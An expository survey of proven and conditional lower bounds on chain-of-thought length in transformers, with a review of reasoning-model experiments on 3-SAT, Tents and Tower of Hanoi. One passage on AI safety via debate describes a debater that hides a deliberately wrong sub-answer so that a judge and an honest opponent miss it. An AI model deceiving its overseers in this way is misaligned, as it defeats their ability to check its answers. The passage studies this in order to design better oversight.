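- **Triplet matching:** does a list contain two numbers that, added to the last number, give a multiple of m?
- **Reachability:** does a path lead from one given point of a network to another, if connections can be one-way?

For majority, suppose the summary has one bit. Take three prefixes that contain 111, 110 and 100 respectively, plus the same shared bits, half of them 0s and half 1s. There are only two possible summaries, so two of the prefixes must have the same one. If these are the first two, add the suffix 001 to both. Leaving out the shared bits, the inputs are then 111001, which has a majority of 1s, and 110001, which has three 0s and three 1s. Similar suffixes work for the other pairs.

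The model can now distinguish the two inputs only through the individual tokens it selects from the prefix. The proof prevents this by placing shared bits at the positions it selects. For b = 1, this takes up to 12 shared bits per chain token, one 0 and one 1 for each pairing of the two summaries with the three suffixes. If the chain is shorter than about n/12, all of these bits fit, so the model writes the same chain and the same answer for both inputs, and one of the answers is wrong.

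As with hard attention, the constant gets worse quickly as the summary grows. A 10-bit summary requires about 2.1 million shared bits per token, so the proof only guarantees that the chain has at least about n/2,100,000 tokens. Nobody knows which values of a and b, if any, describe a real model.

The two methods also give different results for parity, which needs no chain in the BAPO model because the summary can be the parity of the prefix. Some problems that need a chain need only a short one. For example, if each entry of a list gives the position of another entry, following √n of these pointers takes only √n tokens.

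Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, on inputs with n up to 101. Each size had 250 instances with the answer yes and 250 with the answer no. Without reasoning, or with the least the developers allow, accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 was almost always right on all three problems, and its token use grew roughly linearly with n. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at n = 101, or 80 to 90 per input item. It was right only about 75% of the time on majority at the larger sizes. On tasks that are easy in the BAPO model, such as finding the largest number in a list, GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens.

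Linear growth in what a model writes doesn't show that it needs to write that much, so the group also switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in a fixed number of words. Limits of 50 and 100 words improved accuracy only partly. With 200 words, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect at n = 101 on triplet matching and reachability. That is about two words per item, which is consistent with a linear minimum but far below what the models use by default. The majority test was less informative because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total.

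### Why these methods stop near linear length

Both methods allow the model unlimited computing power in some places, which makes their lower bounds more general but also limits them. In the BAPO model, n + 1 tokens are enough for any decision problem. The model copies the input, and wherever we cut the text, either the prefix or the suffix contains a complete copy. Whatever computes the summary or the next token can determine the answer from that copy, even for problems that no computer can solve. So no proof in this model can give a lower bound above n + 1. The hard-attention model has a similar loophole, since a growing vocabulary lets a single token represent the whole input.

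Tomlinson and colleagues define a stricter version of BAPO in which the summary is subject to the same information limits as everything else. This closes the loophole, but they leave open whether any problem needs more than linearly many tokens in this version.

For more realistic transformers, proving a lower bound on chain length would also mean proving one on Turing machine running time. These transformers can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with a chain of about t tokens, so a proof that 3-SAT needs more than n^1.1 tokens would also prove that no multitape Turing machine solves 3-SAT in time n^1.1. Amiri and colleagues note that such bounds have been extremely hard to prove, even for NP-complete problems. Generalised chess is an exception because the time hierarchy theorem already provides a lower bound on its running time.

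### Answers that are long in themselves

The simplest unconditional bound concerns the length of the answer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, n discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 discs must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must move on top of it. Solving the puzzle with n discs therefore takes at least twice as many moves as with n − 1 discs, plus one. This gives a minimum of 2^n − 1 moves, which the recursive method achieves.

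With a fixed vocabulary, a token can represent only a limited number of moves, so the number of tokens needed to write out a Tower of Hanoi solution grows exponentially with the number of discs. At one token per move and 100 tokens per second, 20 discs take almost three hours, 30 discs take 124 days and 64 discs take nearly 6 billion years. The argument applies to any model that has to write down the moves, including looped transformers and models that choose tokens at random, and it doesn't involve Turing machines or assumptions about attention.

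The bound does not apply to every question about the puzzle. A model can say whether a solution exists in one token, because the answer is always yes. Individual moves are also easy to work out. If the discs are numbered from the smallest, the disc that moves at step k of the shortest solution is one plus the number of zeros at the end of k in binary. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, so disc 3 moves at step 12. A program of a few lines can describe the complete solution.

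Other planning problems can also have exponentially long solutions. The binary counter in STRIPS takes 2^n − 1 steps. In Culberson's Sokoban construction, the number of moves is proportional to the running time of the simulated machine, so a machine that counts through all n-bit numbers gives a puzzle with polynomially many cells but an exponentially long solution.

How long a solution is and how hard it is to decide whether one exists are separate questions:

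| Problem | Chain for deciding whether a solution exists | Length of a written solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n discs | none needed | at least 2^n − 1 moves |
| 3-SAT, n variables | superpolynomial if P ≠ NP | n bits |
| STRIPS planning, n conditions | superpolynomial if P ≠ PSPACE | up to 2^n − 1 steps |

A 3-SAT solution is short and any difficulty lies in finding it, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to find and only the list of moves is long. A test that asks a reasoning model to write out every move can therefore exceed the model's context even if it makes no mistakes. At one token per move, a context of 256,000 tokens is too short for 18 discs, which take 262,143 moves.

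## Random sampling, trained weights and outside help

The conditional bounds on chain length assume one fixed transformer that picks each token deterministically and runs without outside help. In practice, developers train larger models, the models sample tokens at random, and users run many copies at once or let them call other programs. The bound for TQBF still holds under most of these changes, but some require a stronger conjecture than P ≠ PSPACE.

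### Weights that grow with the input

A single trained model has fixed weights, so the original argument covers it. But a developer could train a new, larger model whenever the inputs get longer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this case by allowing a different transformer for every input length n, with a constant number of layers, a constant number of bits per number, and O(log n) numbers for each token.

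In this model, about T tokens are enough to evaluate any logic circuit with T gates. The numbers that represent a token's position contain the circuit's wiring, specifying the type of the next gate and the two earlier positions that feed into it. For the circuit "x2 and not x1", positions 1 and 2 hold the inputs. The transformer writes the value of "not x1" at position 3, then combines the values at positions 2 and 3 and writes the answer at position 4.

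Li and colleagues proved that with chains of polynomial length, such transformers decide exactly the problems in P/poly. These are the problems that logic circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. Equivalently, a computer can solve them in polynomial time if it is given a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length. In these transformers, the position numbers serve as the advice.

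Advice can contain answers that no algorithm could find. Suppose an input of n ones stands for the question of whether the n-th computer program ever stops. There is only one input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough, although no algorithm answers the question for every n. So P ≠ PSPACE doesn't rule out that TQBF is in P/poly, and the length bound now needs the conjecture that some problem in PSPACE lies outside P/poly (PSPACE ⊄ P/poly). If this is true, no series of transformers with polynomially many weights decides TQBF with polynomially many tokens, because a polynomial-size circuit could reproduce all the decoding steps.

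Without the limit on the number of weights, a table of all the answers would be enough, but such a table soon becomes impractically large as inputs get longer. A trillion 16-bit weights contain 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which could store a one-bit answer for every 43-bit input, or about five characters of text.

P/poly also sets no limit on how long training can take. If a single procedure produced the weights for each n in polynomial time, a computer could train the model and then run it in polynomial time, so the problem would be in P, or in its randomised counterpart if training uses random numbers. The stronger conjecture is needed only if training may take longer than polynomial time.

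### The collapse if PSPACE were in P/poly

PSPACE ⊄ P/poly implies P ≠ PSPACE, since P lies inside P/poly, but nobody has proved the converse. There is still good evidence for the stronger conjecture. In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if NP were inside P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, Σ2P. The hierarchy consists of the problems that we can express with a fixed number of quantifier blocks followed by a polynomial-time check. If it collapsed to Σ2P, one block of ∃ quantifiers followed by one block of ∀ quantifiers would be enough for every problem in the hierarchy.

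If PSPACE were inside P/poly, even TQBF would be in Σ2P. Some circuit C of polynomial size would then decide all quantified formulas up to a given length. We can test whether a proposed circuit is correct by comparing its answers with each other:

- For a formula that starts with ∀x, C must answer yes exactly when it answers yes both for x = true and for x = false.
- For a formula that starts with ∃x, C must answer yes exactly when it answers yes for at least one of the two values.
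- For a formula with no variables left, C must give the correct value.

A circuit that passes these tests on every formula is right about formulas with no variables, therefore also about those with one variable, and so on. So a formula is true exactly when *there exists* a circuit that answers yes for it and passes the tests *for all* formulas. This statement has only two blocks of quantifiers, no matter how many the original formula has. Most complexity theorists consider such a collapse to two blocks unlikely, but no known theorem rules it out.

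Advice also affects bounds that didn't depend on a conjecture. Generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, but nobody has proved that EXPTIME contains a problem outside P/poly, so the superpolynomial bound for chess becomes conditional if developers may train a new model for each board size. The bound for regular expressions with a "repeat this part twice" symbol remains a theorem, because that problem is complete for exponential memory, which is enough to search all functions of n bits for one that has no small circuit.

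### Sampled tokens

A model that samples its tokens may answer the same question differently each time. The randomised counterpart of P is BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time), the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time computer with random bits answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The exact threshold doesn't matter, because repeating the computation and taking the majority answer reduces the error. The majority of 101 independent answers, each right with probability 2/3, is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

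A computer with random bits can reproduce a sampled chain, up to negligible rounding errors, by drawing each token with the model's probabilities. If polynomially many sampled tokens were enough to decide TQBF with at least two-thirds accuracy on every formula, TQBF would be in BPP, and so would all of PSPACE. The length bound therefore depends on BPP ≠ PSPACE. If that conjecture holds, then for every fixed transformer and every polynomial limit on length, there are infinitely many formulas that the model answers correctly less than two thirds of the time.

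Many theorists expect that P = BPP, which would make BPP ≠ PSPACE equivalent to P ≠ PSPACE. Even if P and BPP differ, BPP = PSPACE would cause the collapse described above, because BPP is contained in Σ2P. For generalised chess, however, allowing random sampling is enough to make the bound conditional, because nobody has proved that BPP ≠ EXPTIME.

Sampling adds nothing to models that already have polynomial advice, because BPP lies inside P/poly. Charles Bennett and John Gill proved this by generalising a result of Leonard Adleman's. For inputs of 100 bits, repeating a randomised algorithm enough times and taking the majority answer brings the probability of error on each input below e^-100. There are 2^100 such inputs, so the probability that the random bits give a wrong answer on at least one of them is below 2^100 × e^-100, or about 5 × 10^-14. Some fixed list of random bits therefore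 gives the right answer on every 100-bit input, and this list can serve as advice.

Randomness allows models to run randomised algorithms directly. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) proves that for every Turing machine that makes random choices, some chain-of-thought transformer generates the same distribution over texts after a simple rule removes the intermediate text. The proof requires numbers of unlimited precision.

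*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* applies this to approximate counting, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a formula. For some formulas, random trials give a good estimate in polynomial time, although exact counting is intractable. A model that samples its reasoning tokens can run such trials, but a model that reasons in hidden states and samples only its output has to find the estimate deterministically. The paper proves that this is a disadvantage by assuming that some counting problems have fast randomised approximations but no fast deterministic ones. That assumption conflicts with a slightly stronger version of P = BPP, so sampling the reasoning may have no advantage in principle. In the paper's experiments, sampled chains still produced a more even selection of valid graph colourings than a looped transformer did.

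### Many chains at once

Users can also run a model many times on the same question and take the most common answer. Running k chains of t tokens takes about k × (n^2 + t^2) steps. If k and t are polynomial in n, so is the number of steps, and this method still cannot solve TQBF if BPP ≠ PSPACE, as conjectured.

Running k chains in parallel lowers the minimum length of each chain by a factor of only about √k. If a problem takes T steps even with random choices, and the chains are longer than the input, each chain needs at least about √(T/k) tokens. For T = 10^24, a single chain needs at least about 10^12 tokens. With a million chains, the minimum falls to about 10^9 tokens per chain, but the minimum total rises to about 10^15.

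Parallel runs can fail to help when each run only guesses. Suppose a model picks an assignment for a 3-SAT formula at random, checks it, and answers yes if the assignment satisfies the formula. Each run is short, but if the formula has 50 variables and only one satisfying assignment, a run succeeds with probability 2^-50, so the model needs on the order of 10^15 runs.

Long chains can be far better than short ones even for easy problems. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a graph with two separate, identical parts. The model must identify which of two points is connected to a starting point, so guessing is right half the time. In one version, each part is a row of d crossings, with two routes from each crossing to the next, one of length l and one of length 2l. The model isn't told which route is shorter, and it can only look up the neighbours of points it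 has already reached.

With d = 500, a run of 1.2 × l × d look-ups is longer than the shortest path, but it is correct with probability at most 0.5 + e^-15, or about 0.5000003. A majority vote would need roughly 500 billion such runs to be correct two thirds of the time, while a single run twice as long can be correct more than 99.99% of the time. The number of short runs needed grows exponentially with d.

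This theorem concerns look-ups, and Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that the number a chain makes is at most proportional to its length. Their result for transformers is weaker and depends on a conjecture about small circuits. It states that polynomially many chains of *constant* length do hardly better than guessing, while one chain of polynomial length always succeeds. In experiments with small trained transformers and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, slightly shorter chains sometimes required far more parallel runs for the same accuracy. Because the task is in P, the result concerns how to divide a polynomial budget and doesn't give a lower bound for hard problems.

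### Tools and solvers

A model that can call a satisfiability solver only has to copy the formula into the call and read the result. The text is about as long as the formula, however long the solver runs. Bounds on chain length don't apply to such a system unless we add the solver's running time to the length of the chain.

Suppose a model writes t tokens and its tools run for R steps in total. A computer can reproduce the whole process in about n^2 + t^2 + R steps. If the problem takes T steps, with T well above n^2, then either the model must write at least about √T tokens or the tools must run for at least about T steps. If the text length and the tools' running time are both polynomial, the model still cannot solve TQBF, under the same conjectures as before.

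Tools are still very useful, because a solver can take a step much faster than a model can generate a token. For 3-SAT with 100 variables, the illustration of 1.30703^n steps gave 4.3 × 10^11, which would take a model 135 years at 100 tokens a second. A program that does a billion steps a second would finish in about seven minutes, but with 200 variables it would need nearly six million years. The program is ten million times faster than the model, yet this extends the feasible size by only about 60 variables.

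A database or a search engine can also act as advice, because someone may have spent a long time computing the answers it stores. If its contents can grow with the input length, the bound again needs the assumption that PSPACE ⊄ P/poly.

The next table lists what each kind of system requires for a superpolynomial bound on chain length.

| System | TQBF | 3-SAT | Generalised chess |
|---|---|---|---|
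| Fixed weights, no sampling | P ≠ PSPACE | P ≠ NP | no conjecture |
| Fixed weights, sampling, up to polynomially many runs | BPP ≠ PSPACE | NP ⊄ BPP | BPP ≠ EXPTIME |
| Polynomially many weights for each input length, with or without sampling | PSPACE ⊄ P/poly | NP ⊄ P/poly | EXPTIME ⊄ P/poly |
| Polynomial-time tools | as without tools | as without tools | as without tools |
| Tools with unlimited running time | no bound | no bound | no bound |

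The assumptions behind the bounds on growth rates need similar changes. For example, to extend the Satisfiability Hypothesis's bound to sampled chains, we have to assume that randomised algorithms can't solve 3-SAT in time O(2^(n^(1−ε))) either.

### Finding an answer and checking it

A chain that checks a solution can be much shorter than one that finds it. For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, a model can write down an assignment in 100 tokens and check each clause in one token, for a total of 530. If a hint or a lucky guess gives the model a satisfying assignment, this short chain proves that the formula is satisfiable. The lower bounds allow short correct chains on satisfiable formulas because they apply to a model that must find the answer on every input, including formulas with no satisfying assignment.

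TQBF has no short certificates unless NP = PSPACE. If every true formula had a certificate that a computer could check in polynomial time, TQBF would be in NP, and so would every problem in PSPACE, since they all reduce to TQBF. The obvious certificate is a winning strategy for the ∃ player. In a formula with 40 variables and alternating quantifiers, the opponent has 20 moves, so the strategy has to cover 2^20, or about a million, combinations of those moves. NP ≠ PSPACE is a stronger assumption than P ≠ PSPACE, because P could differ from PSPACE even if every true formula had a short certificate.

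*Rethinking the Unsolvable* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which appears to show that prompting extends what models can solve, relies on this distinction. It compares ordinary chain-of-thought prompts with "Algorithm of Thought" prompts, which demonstrate a search with backtracking. It states that the class of problems solvable with polynomial-length reasoning is P with ordinary prompts and NP with search prompts.

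However, the result for ordinary chains counts every token, while the result for search prompts counts only those on the successful path. The definition allows a total of O(b^a) tokens for a path of length a, where b is a constant greater than 1. With b = 2 and a path of 100 tokens, the total could be about 10^30. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that an exhaustive search may take exponentially many tokens, which they attribute to ETH. ETH is now refuted, but P ≠ NP still implies a superpolynomial total in the worst case.

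The theorem therefore restates the definition of NP, with a successful chain as the certificate, and even this requires a change to the published proof. In that proof, the checker computes the one token that the model would write next and compares it with the certificate. But if each next token were determined, the checker could generate the whole chain without a certificate, and the problem would be in P. The proof works if the model can choose between several tokens and a yes-answer requires only that *some* possible chain succeeds. A real model still has to find that chain. If every token it generates counts toward the chain's length, a fixed transformer with polynomial-length chains decides only problems in P, whatever fixed prompt it receives.

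The experiments show that prompts can make a large difference on problems of a given size. On 100 difficult instances of Vertex Cover, an NP-hard network problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode solved 2% with plain examples, 21% with step-by-step examples and 31% with search examples. On a trip-planning task, it solved 4%, 26% and 40%, respectively. Each task was tested at only one level of difficulty, so the results don't measure how the number of tokens grows.

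### Interactive proofs

A computer that can't solve a problem alone may still be able to check the answer with help from a more powerful one. In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier with random bits exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power but may send false messages. If the correct answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier, and if it is no, every prover fails with high probability. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs, and Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE.

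The proof builds on a method for checking a sum without adding up all its terms. The earlier formula (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) has five satisfying assignments. The product of its clauses' algebraic expressions is 1 for these five and 0 for the other three, so adding up the products gives the number of satisfying assignments. The verifier can check this number as follows.

1. The prover adds up the product over all values of x2 and x3, leaving x1 open, and sends the result, 2 + x1. The verifier adds the values at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 and gets 2 + 3 = 5, as claimed.
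2. The verifier picks a random number for x1, say 7. The prover must now show that the remaining sum is 2 + 7 = 9.
3. They do the same for x2 and x3. In the end every variable has a random value, and the verifier can evaluate the product on its own.

A prover that claimed there were six solutions would have to send a different line in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier happens to pick that point, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. For n variables, the verifier needs only n such rounds instead of 2^n additions. For quantified formulas, the protocol uses a product for each ∀ and a similar expression for each ∃, with extra steps that keep the polynomials small.

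A transformer that samples its tokens could act as the verifier with a chain of polynomial length. But if BPP ≠ PSPACE, the prover can't also be a transformer with polynomial chains, because the verifier could then run the prover and decide TQBF alone. The verifier also needs randomness, because the prover could predict every question from a deterministic verifier and send a transcript of the whole conversation at once. That transcript would be an ordinary certificate, so only problems in NP would have such proofs.

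### Debate between two models

The verifier doesn't need random bits when two provers argue against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this setup as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which one wins.

The mathematical analysis of debate replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. With no statements, the judge can decide the problems in P. One statement gives NP, two opposing statements give Σ2P, and each further statement adds another quantifier. If the number of statements can grow polynomially, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. For a quantified formula, the debate is the game between the ∃ player and the ∀ player. With 40 variables there are about 10^12 possible lines of play, but the judge only checks the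 formula for the one the players choose.

Another of their examples is counting the primes below 2^40. One debater, Alice, states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, and subtracting gives the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks that half. After 40 rounds, only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

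The theorem assumes optimal play, so the debater on the correct side must always find a winning reply, which may take unlimited computing power. The judge must also apply the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. If both debaters were fixed transformers with polynomial chains, a computer could run the debate in polynomial time, so the debate again could not decide TQBF if BPP ≠ PSPACE.

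*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the debaters are all-powerful, a judge who reads only O(log n) bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with polynomial advice. One debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to an error, so the judge only has to check one step. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log2 s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates, although the transcript still contains the value of every gate.

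Debaters with limited computing power face a different problem, obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a question into smaller ones and answers one of them wrongly, in a way that hides the error from both sides. With 1,000 smaller questions, an honest opponent who has to pick one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The proposed remedy lets the opponent assign probabilities to the answers instead of having to find the wrong one.

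According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, also works for debaters with limited computing power, but for a narrower class of problems. The prover-estimator protocol covers more of the problems that can be split repeatedly, but it adds a condition called stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates must not change the final answer.

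Experiments on debate with language models have given mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate did not significantly improve on asking the weaker judge directly when the judge had access to the same information as the debaters. In another experiment, where only the debaters could see the full text, training them against each other raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

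## What reasoning models do on NP-hard and PSPACE-complete tasks

If P ≠ PSPACE, every fixed transformer with polynomial-length chains gets infinitely many quantified formulas wrong. This is little help in predicting how a model will score on a particular test, which contains at most a few thousand inputs of modest size. Typical inputs may be far easier than the worst ones, or so short that even exhaustive search fits into the model's context. The model can also stop early or guess instead of writing the chain that a correct answer requires, and a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

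### Where random formulas are hard

Most tests on 3-SAT use random formulas, whose difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. A given assignment violates a random clause of three different variables with probability 1/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying assignments on average. For n = 100, this is about 5 × 10^12 with 300 clauses and about 0.00002 with 600. With 427 clauses, the average is still about 219,000 even though many formulas have no satisfying assignments, because a minority have very many.

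*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) puts the boundary at about 4.267 clauses per variable. For large n, almost all random formulas below this ratio are satisfiable and almost all above it are not. Satisfiability solvers take longest near the boundary, where solutions are rare and contradictions appear late, so a solver has to search deeply before it can rule out a choice. With fewer clauses there are many solutions, and with more clauses a wrong choice soon leads to a contradiction.

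This peak concerns average-case hardness, the difficulty of typical inputs from some distribution. Researchers found it by running solvers, and it doesn't follow from P ≠ NP, which is only about the worst case. Formulas near the peak can still be easy for solvers at the sizes given to language models. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) used the solver MiniSat to find the correct answers for formulas with up to 140 variables.

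### Language models on 3-SAT

Hazra and colleagues gave five models random formulas with at most 10 variables, written either as lists of clauses or as puzzles about choosing dishes that satisfy every guest. The models had to find a satisfying assignment or report that there was none. Near the boundary, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10%. DeepSeek R1, the only model run with a separate allowance for long reasoning, did better in the hard region than the other four in the easy regions.

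R1's output also grew with the length of the input, while the other models wrote about the same amount at every length. But R1's token use didn't match how hard the formulas were for a solver. It stayed high even for formulas with many more clauses than those at the boundary, because R1 tried several strategies before concluding that a formula had no solution.

R1 often abandoned its search with parts of the tree unexplored. It also made bookkeeping errors, such as checking 47 of 48 clauses or treating a variable as set after backtracking had unset it. These formulas don't need a very long search. Ten variables have 1,024 assignments, and ruling out a wrong one takes about eight clause checks on average, so trying every assignment takes about 8,200 checks. Backtracking usually needs far fewer, and R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens. The failures therefore reflect how R1 searched rather than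 a lower bound on the length of the chain.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models on larger formulas. Most of them answered "satisfiable" to nearly every formula, which gives high accuracy when most formulas are satisfiable. To correct for this, the researchers paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable version made by a small edit, such as negating one literal or deleting one clause, and gave credit only when a model got both right. Under this scoring, always answering "satisfiable" scores 0% and guessing at random scores 25% on average.

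GPT-5 solved 79% of pairs with 25 variables, but models not trained for long reasoning typically solved fewer than 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5's score fell to 35%, and only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. The 35% score apparently excludes unfinished runs, since counting them as failures would limit the score to about 20%. GPT-5 often ran out of time, but it also made errors in runs that finished.

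GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables on 2-SAT, which has two literals per clause and can be solved in polynomial time. This suggests that the number of variables alone wasn't the obstacle, although shorter clauses also make a formula easier to read and check.

The benchmark *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) generates instances of 25 NP-complete problems at adjustable sizes, and every model tested scored below 10% at the highest difficulty. Low scores like these depend partly on the set-up, and longer reasoning helps on some NP-hard problems. In Xia and colleagues' experiment on Vertex Cover, the same step-by-step prompt gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 1% without its thinking mode and 21% with it. Taking the best of three answers without thinking raised the rate only to 4%.

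### Failures on puzzles that need little search

A model can also fail on problems that require no difficult search. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) tests models on Tents, a puzzle in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid so that no two tents touch and each row and column contains a given number of them. Estermann and Wattenhofer say that a program can solve the puzzles they used in time proportional to the number of cells.

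For the puzzles that R1 and o3-mini solved, token use grew roughly linearly with the number of cells. No model solved a puzzle with more than 100 cells. o3-mini's token use peaked at around that size and then fell. The other models also failed on the larger puzzles, but their token use showed no such peak. At a higher reasoning effort, o3-mini solved larger puzzles but used more tokens on small ones that it could already solve.

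*SATQuest* (2025) also reports that o3-mini's responses became shorter at high complexity when the task was to find a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes a formula satisfiable, or a minimal set of clauses that can't all be satisfied together. The number of tokens also isn't a reliable measure of reasoning quality. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed 85 Tents puzzles solved by DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3 models and found almost no correlation between the two.

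*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), the best-known experiment of this type, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles, with 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost always right with five discs, but models began to fail at about eight. In all four puzzles, accuracy eventually fell to near zero as the puzzles grew. Token use rose with puzzle size until about the point where accuracy reached near zero, then declined, usually far below the limit of 64,000 tokens.

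Critics objected that the longer solutions didn't fit within the token limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that writing a Hanoi move takes 10 tokens. At this rate, a solution for 12 discs takes 40,950 tokens and one for 13 discs takes 81,910, so the objection is correct for 13 or more discs. But a solution for eight discs takes only 2,550 tokens. The limit would explain failures at this size only if the model rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, which would take about 5M^2 tokens for M moves, or 325,000 for eight discs.

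Some of the river-crossing puzzles may also have been impossible. In these puzzles, pairs made up of a person and their agent must cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a three-person boat can get at most five pairs across under these rules. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat of that size for all the larger puzzles, so no model could solve those with six or more pairs. This doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

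Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same number of discs. If the difficulty had been finding a method, this should have helped. An error rate per move is a better explanation. If each move goes wrong independently with a fixed probability, the chance of a flawless solution falls quickly:

| Discs | Moves | No error, if 1% of moves go wrong | No error, if 0.1% of moves go wrong |
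|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this type of failure can be fixed. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It called GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, separately for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

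The system generated several answers for each move and accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, the wrong move wins about one vote in a billion. Under these assumptions, the chance of any mistake over a million moves is about 0.1%. Errors weren't fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced the correlation between errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often contained confused reasoning.

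This method removes errors but doesn't shorten the solution. The model generated at least three answers per move, more than three million in total. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to search for one. The same system could probably run a backtracking search on a 3-SAT formula reliably, but it would still have to go through every step.

| Experiment | Did token use grow with size? | Did accuracy fall where the growth stopped? | Main cause of failure |
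|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues, 3-SAT | yes for R1, hardly for the others | no clear link | stopping early and bookkeeping errors |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3-SAT with GPT-5 | most runs hit the time limit at 50 variables | can't be separated from the time limit | time limit and errors |
| Estermann and Wattenhofer, Tents | yes, roughly linearly in solved puzzles | yes for o3-mini, not for the others | errors in a long deduction |
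| Shojaee and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | yes, up to a point | yes, at about the same size | errors, and the token limit from 13 discs |
| Meyerson and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | yes, in proportion to the moves | no failure | none |

The failures in these experiments cannot be attributed mainly to the length that a correct search requires. When the task is easy and the method obvious, token use can grow while accuracy remains high. On Tomlinson and colleagues' three problems, for example, GPT-5.2's token use grew linearly and its accuracy was high.

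### Newer models and written programs

The 2025 models in these experiments are now outdated. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) tests 12 models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol. It pairs 12 NP-complete problems with similar problems in P, for example colouring a network with three colours (NP-complete) and with two (in P). For each problem, the model had to write a Python program that solved every test case, including large ones.

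On average, the models solved 35.4% of the NP-complete problems and 63.8% of their counterparts in P. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.4% and 94.4% respectively, and on satisfiability alone it scored 76.9% on 3-SAT and 97.4% on 2-SAT. Every model did worse on the NP-complete problems, as one might expect from complexity theory, but most failures were unrelated to exponential running time. Of the failed test cases for NP-complete problems, 44.1% were crashes, 33.2% were wrong answers and 22.7% were timeouts. Allowing ten seconds instead of one raised the average score only from 28.5% to 31.9%.

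The wording of the problems mattered too. Sayeedi and colleagues had a language model rewrite each problem repeatedly, without changing the answer, until a panel of other models failed to solve it. The gap between the two groups of problems was 24.6 percentage points on the original wording and 14.5 on the final versions. They suggest that part of the original gap came from the models' familiarity with textbook descriptions.

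As with calls to a solver, bounds on chain length don't apply directly to this test, because the program does the searching after the model has finished writing.

### PSPACE-complete tasks

Sayeedi and colleagues list PSPACE among the classes their benchmark leaves out, and the other experiments above use problems in NP or puzzles with a known method. The general versions of the tasks in RegexPSPACE and SokoBench are PSPACE-complete, but good results on small instances wouldn't conflict with the theory.

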